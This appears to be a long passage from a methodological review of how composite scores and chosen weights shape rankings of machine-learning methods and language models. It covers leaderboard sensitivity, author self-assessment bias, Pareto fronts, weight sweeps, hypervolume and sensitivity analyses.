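Execution rankings depended heavily on the choice of scenarios. Among the 13 teams with both results, public and hidden execution scores had a rank correlation of −0.13, which is not distinguishable from zero. Team C fell from 72.73 on the public scenarios to 45.45 on the hidden ones, while two other teams rose from 45.45 to 63.64.

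### 10,000 sets of weights

In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) tested different weights on a much larger ranking, the second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks 4,576 language models by their average score on six benchmarks. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights and counted how often a model other than the official leader came first.

The answer depends on how far the weights may stray from equality. Sha and Zhao drew them from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random weights that add up to 1. Its setting, alpha, controls their spread. At alpha = 1, every possible set of weights is equally likely, including sets that put nearly everything on one benchmark. Higher values keep the weights closer to equal. The middle column of this table is calculated from the formula for the distribution:

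| Alpha | Average weight of a benchmark, with standard deviation | Draws with a different leader |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.7% ± 4.8 points | 12% |
| 5 | 16.7% ± 6.7 points | 19% |
| 1 | 16.7% ± 14.1 points | 38% |
| 0.1 | 16.7% ± 29.5 points | 63% |

At alpha = 0.1, one or two benchmarks usually get most of the weight, which is a severe test, and hardly anyone would publish such a score. The weights in the first two rows are closer to those reasonable people might disagree about, and with them the leader stays first in more than four out of five draws. Even so, 23 different models came first at least once at alpha = 1. The official leader ranks only 441st on the MATH benchmark, so its overall rank is of little use to anyone choosing a model for mathematics.

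The percentages probably don't apply to a paper that compares six methods, because a leaderboard with thousands of entries, many of them variants of the same few models, has more entries with similar scores near the top.

*The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) measures a ranking's stability as the share of all possible weights that produce it, and notes that a fragile ranking can make the weights look cherry-picked. For the invented methods A and B, the swap weight of 7 means that A wins only if accuracy gets more than seven-eighths of the total weight, so A's win has a stability of 12.5%. But that share depends on the units. If the score measured savings in steps of 7% instead of 1%, the tie would come at equal weights and A's share would be 50%, with no change to the methods. A low share is a reason to ask for a justification of the weights, but it doesn't prove that they are wrong.

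### Choosing benchmarks is also choosing weights

Sha and Zhao also tried leaving benchmarks out. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.96), so dropping MMLU-Pro should change little. Only about 2.7% of the pairs switch order when it is dropped (tau = 0.946 between the old and new rankings), and nine of the top ten models stay in the top ten. But the leader drops to fourth, and 1,477 models move by more than 100 places.

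Dropping two benchmarks can move the ranking further. The best selection of four gives a tau of 0.943 with the full ranking, and the worst gives 0.764. Sha and Zhao conclude that which benchmarks to include affects the ranking more than how to weight them. This is plausible, but the distinction isn't sharp, because leaving a benchmark out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Reporting the plain average of four benchmarks is therefore a rather extreme choice of weights, though researchers who do it may feel that they have avoided choosing any.

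Including two benchmarks that measure the same thing doubles the weight of whatever they measure. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tested this by adding copies of existing benchmarks to a collection of published scores for 354 model configurations. With equal weights, the copies moved a configuration by 1.95 places on average. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced the average shift to 0.63 places. Both shifts are small in a list of 354, though two places would be a lot in a table of six methods.

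Rankings sometimes include two versions of the same metric by accident. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* reports that this happened in three of 138 medical imaging competitions. Sensitivity and recall, for example, are two names for the same formula.

### Rankings that hold

Several recent benchmarks have produced similar rankings when their weights were changed. *StoreBench* (2026) ranks seven models by how well they run an online shop, with weights of 0.7 for business results, 0.2 for reliability and 0.1 for continuity. Its authors recomputed the ranking with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and again with business results alone. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, in fifth and sixth place, changed order.

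Reasonable weights can do little to change the order of the top two models, because the winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, beats the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.8, on business results (0.61 to 0.57) and reliability (about 0.85 to 0.83), and the two are almost equal on continuity. The weights do decide the order of Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, because Gemini has better business results (0.44 to 0.40) but is less reliable (about 0.72 to 0.80). These comparisons rely on working backwards from the printed composites.

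*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) scores how far language models change their tone when a prompt asks for it, using a composite with four constants that its authors set by judgement. They also tried other ways of combining the measurements, and every resulting ranking had a tau of at least 0.79 with the published one. The same four models always filled the top four places and the same two always came last, but the models in fifth and sixth place switched under several of the rules.

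Stability at the ends of a table is partly automatic, because a method in last place can't fall and one in first place can't rise. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) checked for this in a ranking of 21 attention mechanisms, the parts of a language model that relate words to one another. When its authors varied the component scores slightly, a method moved by more than one place in 67% of the samples on average. Three methods tied for last place moved that far in only 37%, but a calculation based only on their position at the bottom predicted 38%, so their position could explain their apparent stability. The ranking also had five methods tied for first place, and small changes easily separate ties.

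A large ranking can be stable as a whole while individual places vary widely. *ABAQUS* (2026) scores 4,559 languages by the digital resources available for them. Across 1,000 random changes to the weights, the rank correlation with the original order averaged 0.989 and never fell below 0.955. But within one band of scores, the typical language ranged over 514 places, even after excluding the most extreme 10% of results. Removing the component that measures how many models cover a language lowered the correlation to 0.892, more than any of the random changes to the weights did.

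*CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through experiments from behavioural science, had an even more stable ranking. The order of the models was the same under four sets of weights, including one that ignored two of the three components, but only when the average included all sessions. When it included only the sessions in which the behaviour could be measured, the order of the models in second to fourth place changed. Gemini 3 Flash came first either way.

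## Do new methods do better in evaluations designed by their own authors?

New methods usually do better in the papers that introduce them than in later comparisons by other people. The gap could come from a score that favours the new method, but it could also come from favourable data, badly tuned baselines or several other causes. Most studies can't be used to separate these causes.

### How often authors' methods win in their own papers

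*The self‐assessment trap* (Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, 2011) surveyed 57 papers in which computational biologists assessed their own methods. None presented a method as good but not the best. Most papers that reported a best method used only one or two metrics. When authors used more than two, most of their methods fell short of the best on at least one.

*Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research* recommends using several criteria because usually no method is best on all of them. Combining the criteria into a composite score can hide such mixed results.

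The results were less one-sided in a survey of seven journals. Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, screened about 5,100 articles from 2010 to 2012 and found 55 that compared classification methods on real data. Forty-three of these introduced a new method, and none of the 43 concluded that it was worse than existing ones. But only about a third claimed it was better in general. The rest claimed similar accuracy, with or without another advantage such as speed. The other 12 articles compared only existing methods, and five of them named no clear winner.

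Recent audits of machine-learning papers show the same pattern. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on SMOTE, a technique for training classifiers when one class is rare, such as fraudulent payments. SMOTE creates artificial examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones. Of 69 papers that proposed a new method, 68 reported that it was the best overall, although 41 of those mentioned exceptions. These results can't be combined into a ranking, because a method that comes first in one paper places below the new proposal in later papers that include it.

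New methods win less often on individual datasets. In 29 papers that report results for both the new method and plain SMOTE, the new method won 79% of the 1,395 comparisons that were not ties.

Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026), in *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, examined methods for choosing a model's input variables. In the 25 papers that yielded a figure, the new methods beat every baseline on an average of 78% of the datasets. If six methods were equally good, each would come first on about 17%. When a paper reported several configurations, Ebiele and colleagues used the most favourable one, so the 78% is a generous figure. The share fell from 100% in papers before 2010 to 68.5% in the 2020s, while the average number of baselines rose from 2.6 to 7.7.

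High percentages like these don't prove bias, because new methods ought to improve on old ones and researchers mostly abandon ideas that don't work. A better test is how the same methods perform in other people's papers.

### What happens in later papers

Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, did this for methods that clean up raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. They looked for pairs of methods that the newer method's authors had compared, and that people who had developed neither method compared again later. This is how often the newer method won:

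| Unit of comparison | In the paper introducing the newer method | In later papers by others |
|---|---|---|
| Whole papers (19 pairs) | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Separate tests within papers (28 pairs) | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

A tie counts as half a win. At their later win rate, the newer methods would have won about 12 of the 19 comparisons in their first papers, instead of 18. They won more than half of the later comparisons, so they seem to be better on average, but by less than their authors reported.

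Buchka and colleagues compared the same pairs of methods in both kinds of paper, so their result can't be explained by newer methods facing weaker rivals in their first papers. But the study is small, and they didn't search the literature systematically. They counted wins without measuring their size, and couldn't calculate confidence intervals because many of the comparisons overlap. The person who extracted the results also knew which papers introduced a method.

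### Swapping the designs of two papers

In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) tested two pairs of methods, each pair designed for the same task. They reproduced the results in each method's paper, then tested the method with the datasets, baselines and metrics from the other paper in the pair. Three of the four methods did worse under the other paper's design.

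The first task was to sort cancer patients into subtypes using molecular data. PINSPlus's developers had tested their method on 34 datasets and found subtypes that differed significantly in survival on 25 of them, far more than the three baselines did. NEMO's developers had used ten datasets, more baselines, and criteria that included clinical features as well as survival. Under NEMO's design, PINSPlus was among the three worst methods at finding subtypes with different survival. NEMO still came first under PINSPlus's design.

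The second task was to find genes in simulated data whose activity differed between two groups of samples. The method SFMEB ranked first in 13 of the 15 settings in its own paper, but did worse than every baseline in 17 of the 24 settings in the paper for a rival method, MBCdeg. MBCdeg did worse than every baseline in 10 of the 15 settings in SFMEB's paper.

Nießl and colleagues also swapped the parts of each design one at a time, and the datasets had the largest effect. With its own datasets, PINSPlus ranked first on survival whichever paper's baselines and survival measures they used. The effect of the datasets surprised them, because all ten cancer types in NEMO's datasets were also in PINSPlus's. PINSPlus had found significant differences for nine of the ten in its own version of the data, so the effect probably came from how the two teams had prepared it.

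The choice of metric also affected the results when the metrics measured different things. PINSPlus was only average on the clinical criteria. The gene task provides no evidence about the effect of the metric, because both papers used the same one.

Four methods are too few to estimate how common the problem is. They also came from unusually open papers, because Nießl and colleagues needed public code that still ran. NEMO's good result may be partly due to the design of its original evaluation, which its developers had taken from a benchmark study they had already published, leaving them less freedom to adapt it to NEMO.

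### Neutral comparisons

Boulesteix and colleagues argue that authors of new methods should show that a method is promising and leave the real comparison to other teams. They consider a comparison neutral only if its main purpose is to compare methods, its authors are reasonably neutral, and those authors choose the metrics, methods and datasets rationally.

Papers on new methods also contain some fairly neutral information about the baselines, because their authors have no particular reason to favour one over another. *The self-assessment trap* (2011), a post on the Simply Statistics blog, describes a meeting about programs that match short pieces of DNA to a genome. Every speaker's table ranked the speaker's own program first and one called Bowtie second. The blogger could conclude only that Bowtie was the best. When comparing two methods, Buchka and colleagues likewise counted papers introducing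 a third method as neutral. Boulesteix and colleagues warn, however, that authors may give baselines too little attention for them to perform as well as they could.

People running a neutral comparison may also know the methods less well than their developers. Nießl and colleagues couldn't rule out that their own choice of settings had made some methods look worse. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking developers to check the settings, or by letting them run their own methods, as in a competition. But most users of a method aren't its developers, so a test by non-experts may better predict the results users will get.

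The largest neutral comparison of SMOTE methods is a 2019 benchmark by Kovács, who ran 85 of them on 104 datasets. Intharah and colleagues report that the best method for each type of classifier beat plain SMOTE by an average of only 0.003 to 0.009 on AUC, a measure that runs from 0 to 1.

### Five explanations for the same gap

A method can do better in its first paper than in later ones for at least five reasons. Each would require a different test:

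| Explanation | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The metric favours the method | Rescoring the same results with another metric |
| The datasets favour the method | Using new datasets with the same metric and baselines |
| The authors tuned the baselines poorly | Tuning the baselines properly on the same datasets |
| Authors publish only winners | Finding the unpublished attempts, or repeating the published tests |
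| The method has a narrower purpose than the later test | Testing it only on its intended use |

The cross-design experiment supports the second explanation. The evidence from SMOTE is mixed. New methods won 75% of comparisons on data that their authors had modified or generated, and 80% on original data, so changing the data didn't seem to help them. But in 43 papers that compare results dataset by dataset, the authors omitted 19% of their listed datasets from the comparison with SMOTE. Three papers account for most of the missing results.

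There is a lot of evidence of weak baselines. For *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used a language model to collect 27,723 results from 885 papers on learning from networks, such as molecules or citation links. In 67% of the papers analysed, at least one result was significantly worse than one already on record for the same method. In 38.5% of cases, using the better result would have closed at least half the gap between the method and the best known result on that dataset. Some of these differences may come from luck or different test conditions, and Ritzert didn't correct for the large number of comparisons.

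*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a similar finding by McGreivy and Hakim in 2024. They examined 76 papers claiming that machine learning solves certain equations faster than standard numerical methods, and found that 60 understated the performance of the standard methods. Another team tried to replicate seven papers on improving language models' reasoning with reinforcement learning. They saw no improvement, because the papers had understated how well the models did before training.

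Authors often tune their own methods more thoroughly than the baselines. The developers of one SMOTE variant chose its settings from 294 configurations but tried only two for SMOTE itself. In 35 of the 71 studies whose evaluations Intharah and colleagues examined, researchers chose the new method's settings or the amount of resampling after seeing results on the final evaluation data.

Developers of large language models often don't run their rivals' models themselves. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models with publicly available weights. In 22 of them, the developers had copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports, where the test conditions may have differed. Only eight reports included any evaluation by a third party.

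Publishing only winners can produce a gap even if nobody chooses a favourable metric or neglects a baseline. Suppose many teams invent methods exactly as good as the old ones, so each has a 50% chance of winning a fair test. If only the winning teams publish, new methods win every comparison in their own papers and about half in later ones. Boulesteix and colleagues suspect substantial publication bias because none of the 43 papers they surveyed had a negative result, but they can't count unpublished failures.

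The fifth explanation is that a later test can leave out part of the reason for using a method, which needn't involve any mistake or bias. NEMO can handle patients with some missing measurements, but PINSPlus's evaluation design contains no such patients. SFMEB avoids normalization (here, making gene counts comparable between samples), which can easily go wrong on the kind of data its developers simulated. The rival paper's data didn't test this strength.

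A general gap between first and later papers therefore doesn't show that composite scores cause it. The other four explanations could produce a gap even if every field agreed on a single score.

### What happens when only the score changes

The SMOTE review contains a test that comes close to isolating the score. Intharah and colleagues trained six types of classifier on 106 datasets, with and without SMOTE, and scored the results in several ways:

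| Score | What it measures | Share of 636 comparisons won by SMOTE |
|---|---|---|
| G-mean | Geometric mean of the shares of rare and common cases that the classifier gets right | 83.5% |
| F1 | F-measure with equal weights for precision and recall | 61.8% |
| ROC-AUC | How well the classifier ranks rare cases above common ones | 49.7% |
| PR-AUC | A similar measure that takes precision into account | 34.3% |

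G-mean and F1 are composite scores. The datasets and classifiers are the same in every row, so the differences come from the choice of score. SMOTE looks clearly helpful when measured by G-mean and slightly harmful when measured by PR-AUC.

SMOTE does well on G-mean because it makes the rare class as large as the common one in the training data. A classifier trained on balanced data labels more cases as rare, so it catches more of the real ones but also raises more false alarms. For example, if a classifier goes from catching 60% of fraudulent payments and wrongly flagging 2% of honest ones to catching 90% and wrongly flagging 10%, its G-mean rises from 0.77 to 0.90. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, its precision, the share of flagged payments that are actually fraudulent, falls from about 23% to 8%, but G-mean doesn't measure precision.

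Intharah and colleagues tested random forests and gradient boosting, two strong types of classifier. For both, simply tuning the threshold for labelling a case as rare gave a higher G-mean than using SMOTE.

This is good evidence that a composite score can favour a whole family of methods, but SMOTE's inventors didn't design G-mean, and they didn't use it in 2002. Its use grew from 29% of the studies before 2010 to 71% of those since 2021, and most of the researchers who explain why they chose it say that it is popular. Researchers can therefore end up with a score that suits their methods even if nobody designed it for that purpose.

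The test also compares SMOTE with doing nothing, not a new method with its rivals. When new methods were compared with SMOTE in published papers, they won 83% of the decided comparisons on AUC but only 57% on precision. Those figures come from different mixes of papers, so they don't show how much of the gap is due to the metric.

### The disentanglement papers

Disentanglement research is a well-known case in which successive teams introduced both a method and a metric. They wanted models that compress an image into a short list of numbers, each representing a separate feature such as an object's size, colour or position, but they had no agreed way to measure success.

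*beta-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method of that name and a metric to go with it. The metric compares images that share one feature and tests whether a simple classifier can identify that feature from the numbers the model produces for them. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) pointed out that a model could get a perfect score on this metric without separating every feature. It proposed a replacement metric along with its own method, FactorVAE.

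Two more papers each paired a new method with a new metric. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method beta-TCVAE and the mutual information gap, a metric that checks whether one of the model's numbers carries much more information about a feature than any other. *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, 2018) introduced DIP-VAE and a metric that compares how well the two best numbers predict each feature. Eastwood and Williams also proposed metrics in 2018, but without a new method.

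Most of these metrics aren't composite scores, but the conflict of interest is the same. The teams did have good reason to invent them, since Kim and Mnih had found a flaw in the first metric.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six methods, none of them their own, and compared six metrics. Most of the metrics agreed to some extent, though how much depended on the dataset, and modularity did not fit the pattern. The settings and the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) mattered more than the method, so a lucky run of one method could easily beat an unlucky run of a supposedly better one.

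This suggests that luck and tuning could have produced many of the reported improvements without a favourable metric. Favourable metrics may also have contributed, because two metrics can agree across thousands of models and still disagree about which of two similar methods is better. Locatello and colleagues released more than 10,000 of the trained models, so other researchers could check whether each method ranks higher on its own team's metric than on the others.

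### A study that would settle the matter

Researchers could measure the effect of author-made scores without training any models. They would collect papers that define a composite score, use it to rank the authors' own method, and report all its components. They would then recompute each paper's main table using the scores from rival papers and count how often the authors' method stays first. The datasets, baselines and runs would stay the same, so only the score could change the order.

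Some of the papers on shortening reasoning show what the results might look like:

- O1-Pruner would stay first on ACU, CoT-Valve's score, in its own comparison on Marco-o1-7B, where it led on both accuracy and length.
- CoT-Valve would probably still beat O1-Pruner on AES, which is O1-Pruner's score. With the original weights, O1-Pruner would win only if the unmodified model's answers averaged more than about 4,300 tokens, eight times the length of O1-Pruner's own.
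- LEAD would lose its first place among the trained 7B models on ACU. It gets 1.4 times the original model's accuracy per token, while GDPO gets 2.7 times.

These three are only examples, and LEAD uses a borrowed score. A proper study would need a much larger sample and a fixed rule for choosing the rival scores. With one result from each of 100 papers, a share of about 80% would have a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points.

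The study would also need a control group. A method that starts in first place can only stay there or fall, so some authors' methods would lose first place even if nobody had chosen a favourable score. The researchers should therefore recompute tables from neutral comparisons in the same way. They should also leave out tables in which the winner is best on every component, because no sensible score would change the result. If authors' methods lose first place more often than the winners of similar neutral comparisons do, the author-made scores probably favour them, whereas equal rates would mean only that different scores produce different winners.

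The study couldn't show whether the authors had chosen the score to suit their method or designed the method to score well. For example, O1-Pruner's training reward resembles AES, so an advantage on AES could have either explanation. In both cases, readers can use the recomputed table to see how the method would rank under different priorities.

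## How can a trade-off be reported without an arbitrary weight?

Authors can report each component separately and let readers weigh them. This is often enough, because many comparisons only need to show which methods are worth considering and for whom.

### Pareto fronts

The least committed option is to publish every component and mark the methods on the Pareto front. Kumar and Dobariya, who put the same questions to language models in seven tones, did this alongside their composite score. These are their results for GPT-5-nano, averaged over ten runs:

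| Tone | Accuracy (%) | Tokens | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude | 86.79 | 1,199 | Yes |
| Neutral | 86.37 | 1,216 | No |
| Threatening | 86.91 | 1,234 | Yes |
| Very rude | 86.98 | 1,278 | Yes |
| Polite | 86.18 | 1,366 | No |
| Sycophantic | 86.30 | 1,373 | No |
| Very polite | 86.31 | 1,379 | No |

The rude tone beats four of the others on both accuracy and length, so none of those four would rank first under any sensible weight. The Pareto front doesn't show which of the remaining three is best.

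A method can also stay on the front because of a trivial advantage. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 87.74% right with 797.8 tokens when the tone was very rude, and 90.12% right with 800.5 tokens when it was neutral. The very rude tone is on the front because it used 2.7 fewer tokens. Kumar and Dobariya left it off their list of efficient tones, which is inconsistent with their definition but probably sensible.

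Measurement error also affects the front. On GPT-5-nano, the threatening tone leads the rude tone by 0.12 percentage points, or less than one question out of 570, but single runs with the rude prompt ranged from 85.79% to 87.72%. A plot of the front should therefore show the uncertainty of each point.

The front usually includes more methods as authors add components, because a method that is best on any one component stays on it. If ten methods had random, unrelated results, about three would be on the front with two components, five with three components and eight with five components. Trade-offs put even more methods on the front, because methods that do well on one component tend to do badly on another.

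*Dynaboard* (2021), a platform for testing language models, measures five components: performance (the F-measure), speed, memory, fairness and robustness. The last two measure how rarely a model changes its answer when the names, genders or spelling in a text change. In a comparison of seven models that judge the sentiment of a text, five are on the Pareto front. One of these five gives the same answer to every text. It is the fastest, uses the least memory, and has perfect fairness and robustness because its answer never changes.

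Even a front with many models on it can give developers a reason to build something useful. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, imagine a task on which two simple models get 78% and 81% accuracy and the best model gets 92%. Some users would like a small model that gets 85%, but its developers would gain little from a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy alone. On a plot of accuracy against size, the small model would be on the front as long as no smaller model was as accurate.

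### Matched comparisons

Another option is to compare methods on one component while holding the other equal. The neutral and very rude tones use almost the same number of tokens on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a reader can compare their accuracy directly. The neutral tone is 2.38 points more accurate.

Results rarely line up so neatly, but many methods have a setting that trades accuracy against cost, such as a limit on answer length. Authors can run each method at several settings and draw a curve. Suppose the invented methods A and B give these results:

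| Cost per thousand questions | A's accuracy | B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 70% | 76% |
| $8 | 80% | 79% |
| $12 | 84% | 81% |

With straight lines between the points, the curves cross at about $7.60. B is more accurate for smaller budgets and A for larger ones. The same curves also show the cost of reaching a given accuracy, such as 80%, which costs $8 with A and about $10 with B.

Reporting accuracy at each budget requires no exchange rate between accuracy and money, but the authors still have to choose which budgets to show. B wins at $5 and A wins at $12, so the result depends on which rows they include. The curve should cover the whole range of budgets users are likely to have. Competition organisers can avoid the problem by setting the same limit for everyone. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that EfficientQA, a question-answering contest, did this.

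Trade-off curves can take a lot of compute to produce, because a method that changes a model's training may need a new training run for each point. Authors should also try as many settings for each baseline as for their own method.

### Weight sweeps

Authors can also compute a score for the full range of weights and report where each method wins. For two methods, this gives a single swap point, like those calculated earlier for AES. With more methods, it gives a series of ranges. Kumar and Dobariya's score uses a weight between 0 and 1 for accuracy and gives the rest to token savings. They name the rude tone as the best for GPT-5-nano, but a recalculation from their averages shows that it wins over only part of the range:

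| Weight on accuracy | Winning tone | Value of one more correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.56 | Rude | Under 29,000 tokens |
| 0.56 to 0.74 | Threatening | 29,000 to 63,000 tokens |
| Above 0.74 | Very rude | Over 63,000 tokens |

The last column is more useful than the first because the number of tokens per correct answer doesn't depend on the scaling, while a weight of 0.56 has this meaning only with min-max scaling over these seven tones. Over a thousand questions, the threatening tone yields 1.2 more correct answers than the rude one and uses 34,600 more tokens, or about 29,000 per extra correct answer.

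These boundaries are very uncertain because the differences in accuracy are so small. The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is clearer. The neutral tone is better for anyone who values a correct answer at more than about 3,000 tokens, roughly the length of four answers, and the rude tone is better for anyone who values it less.

The very rude tone is on the front for Gemini but does not win at any weight. That hardly matters here, but a sweep of weights can also miss a method that some users need. On the 7B model, for example, LEAD suits a limit of 4,500 tokens per answer, but it does not win at any penalty once the untouched model is included. It is therefore best to publish a sweep together with the front.

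### Hypervolume

Hypervolume summarises a set of results in one number without explicit weights. With two components, it is the area of the region that the results dominate, measured from a reference point that represents a poor result, and with three or more it is a volume.

The curves for A and B can show how it works. Take 60% accuracy at $15 as the reference point. With a budget between $5 and $8, A's best available setting gets 70%, which is 10 points above the reference, so this part of the area is 3 × 10 = 30. Between $8 and $12 it is 4 × 20 = 80, and between $12 and $15 it is 3 × 24 = 72. A's total is 182. The same calculation gives B 187, so B wins. Other reference points give a different winner:

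| Reference point | A's area | B's area |
|---|---|---|
| 60% at $15 | 182 | 187 |
| 60% at $20 | 302 | 292 |
| 75% at $15 | 47 | 37 |

Moving the reference cost to $20 gives more credit for the $12 settings, where A is better. Moving the reference accuracy to 75% excludes A's weak $5 setting from the calculation and removes almost all the credit for B's $5 setting. All three reference points are defensible.

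Hypervolume has useful properties. A method can't have the larger area if another method at least matches each of its results on both components. Changing the units, for example from dollars to cents, multiplies every area by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. But the reference point acts much like a weight, and readers may not notice it.

Atil and colleagues describe S-Unlearning, their product of forgetting and utility, as the hypervolume of a single result, which is the area of a rectangle. Their correction for random guessing moves the reference point for utility from 0 to 25%. For cost, a natural reference point is the most that the intended users would pay.

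### When one number is needed

People sometimes need a single number. A competition has to have a winner, and a program that searches through thousands of designs needs something to maximise. The OECD manual, written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, offers rules for this case. It argues that fitness for a stated purpose and acceptance by peers justify a composite.

Its first rule is to define what the score should measure, then choose components that measure it instead of using whatever data happen to be available. "Efficiency" is too vague to guide that choice. A definition such as "the money and waiting time needed to answer a customer's question correctly" suggests that the score should count both instead of just tokens.

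A clear purpose also helps to justify the weights. The manual gives the example of gross domestic product, which adds up very different goods and services, weighted by their relative prices. Tokens also have a price, but a correct answer usually doesn't, so authors have to justify the value they give it.

Equal weights also need a reason. The manual says that most composites use them, and warns that they can "disguise the absence of a statistical or an empirical basis". They may also favor one side of the trade-off. If a score has four components for cost and one for accuracy, equal weights give cost 80% of the total weight.

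The manual then calls for a sensitivity analysis that varies the components, the normalization, the weights and the formula, and reports a range of ranks for each entry. The final table should also let readers trace a high score back to the components that produced it.

### When a weight differs from a component's influence

Even a carefully justified weight may not have the effect its authors expect. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013) measured a component's influence by how much the variance of the final score would fall, on average, if that component were the same for everyone. This influence was often very different from the stated weight.

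They imagine a dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights. Suppose the three are unrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the others have a variance of 1. Publications then account for 78% of the variance in the final score, and teaching and administration for 11% each. (The preprint prints 1.6% for each of these two, an apparent slip, since the shares of three unrelated components have to add up to 100%.)

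Giving teaching, administration and publications the same variance doesn't fully solve the problem. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each has an influence of 66%, while publications have only 23%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because teaching and administration share some of their influence.

Paruolo and colleagues also found that a component's weight in real rankings can differ greatly from its influence on the score. The Sustainable Society Index gave equal weights to "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world", but their influences were 67% and 9%. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the weights ranged from 11% to 33%, yet all four components had an influence of around 80% because they were closely correlated. For four of the five additive indices they tested, no set of positive weights would have given the components their stated importance.

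When a score combines accuracy with length, length can dominate the ranking because it usually varies far more. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seven tones differ by less than 3% in accuracy and by about 30% in tokens. Adding the two percentage changes with equal weights would rank the tones almost exactly by length. The only exception is that the neutral tone would rank above the very rude one, despite being 2.7 tokens longer.

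A component's large influence on the ranking isn't necessarily a fault. If methods are equally accurate, length should decide between them. The weight still sets how much extra accuracy makes up for extra length, which is what a user with a budget cares about. A component's influence depends on which methods are in the table, so adding one baseline with very long outputs would change it. Authors should therefore report how closely the final ranking follows each component, and should not call a weight of 50% "equal importance".

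### Forty-seven rankings of 135 countries

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) ranks 135 countries on how they govern AI and includes a thorough sensitivity analysis. Its score gives government policy a weight of 0.6, enabling conditions, such as the rule of law, 0.3 and civil society 0.1.

The team explains where these weights came from. For the first edition, members each divided 100 points among the parts of the index, and government frameworks and actions received 80% of the total. The second edition adapts this weighting to a new structure. Civil society has a weight of only 0.1 because its influence on policy is indirect and the data are harder to compare between countries. Because the team gives its reasons, readers can judge whether they agree with them.

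An audit then recomputed the ranking in 47 ways. Of these, 42 combined one of seven types of normalization, one of three sets of weights (official, equal or random) and one of two types of mean. The other five used rules based on ranks. The top and bottom of the table were stable. When the audit used only linear models, about a third of the countries moved by five places or fewer, and about two-thirds by ten or fewer.

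Adeleke and colleagues publish a range of ranks for each country. Norway is first in all of its range. China is officially 42nd, with a range of 40th to 72nd, and South Africa is officially 77th, with a range of 48th to 79th. The official ranks alone don't show how uncertain the middle of the table is.

The published ranges are still too narrow as a guide to all 47 rankings. They come from 15 combinations that use linear normalization and an arithmetic mean, after removing each country's highest and lowest rank. They exclude the geometric mean, which had the largest effect of any choice. Adeleke and colleagues say the narrower set is easier to interpret and closer to the method they adopted. That is a fair reason to show it, but readers who doubt that good policy can make up for weak civil society also need the other ranges.

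Machine-learning researchers could copy most of this without running any model again, because they would already have the accuracies and costs needed to recompute their ranking 47 times.

### Weights from users' preferences

Authors could also ask users how much each component matters to them. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky use the economic concept of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a product. They conclude that no ranking can satisfy everyone, because two people can get different utility from the same model. They recommend that leaderboards require developers to report properties such as model size, energy use and response time. They also recommend that leaderboards let users set their own weights and filter out models that are too large.

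They suggest estimating the weights for a group of users with a common goal by asking questions about money, such as how much someone would pay to cut a model's response time from 200 to 100 milliseconds. In the example of methods A and B, users would only have to say whether 80 more correct answers per thousand questions are worth $7.

Researchers could instead infer preferences from the models people choose. But Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that companies rarely publish usage figures, and that people may choose a model without knowing about the alternatives.

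*Dynaboard* puts part of this into practice with the Dynascore, which converts every component into points of performance. To find the exchange rate for memory, it sorts the models by performance and compares each model with the next one:

rate = average of (difference in memory ÷ difference in performance), ignoring the sign

It then divides each model's saved memory (16 GB minus the memory used) by this rate. It does the same for speed, fairness and robustness. By default, performance has half the total weight and each of the other four components has an eighth.

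The default rates reflect differences between the models on the leaderboard, not answers from users, and they can depend heavily on a single pair of models. In a recalculation from the rounded sentiment results, the rate for memory is about 2.4 GB per point. Nearly two-thirds of that comes from RoBERTa and T5, whose performance differs by only 0.54 points. RoBERTa performs better and also uses 4.9 GB less memory, so choosing between them involves no trade-off, but the formula counts one because it ignores the sign.

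Without T5, the rate would be about 0.7 GB per point, and each saved gigabyte would count more than three times as much. The order of the other six models would stay the same. But the rates change whenever someone adds a model, so *Dynaboard* advises anyone quoting a Dynascore to give the dataset, weights and date.

*Dynaboard* presents its default weights only as a starting point, and users can change them on the website. With the default weights for sentiment, FastText, a small and fast model, ranks last of seven. It rises to third when a user shifts weight towards speed and memory. DeBERTa and RoBERTa stay in the first two places either way, which helps readers who are unsure what weights to use.

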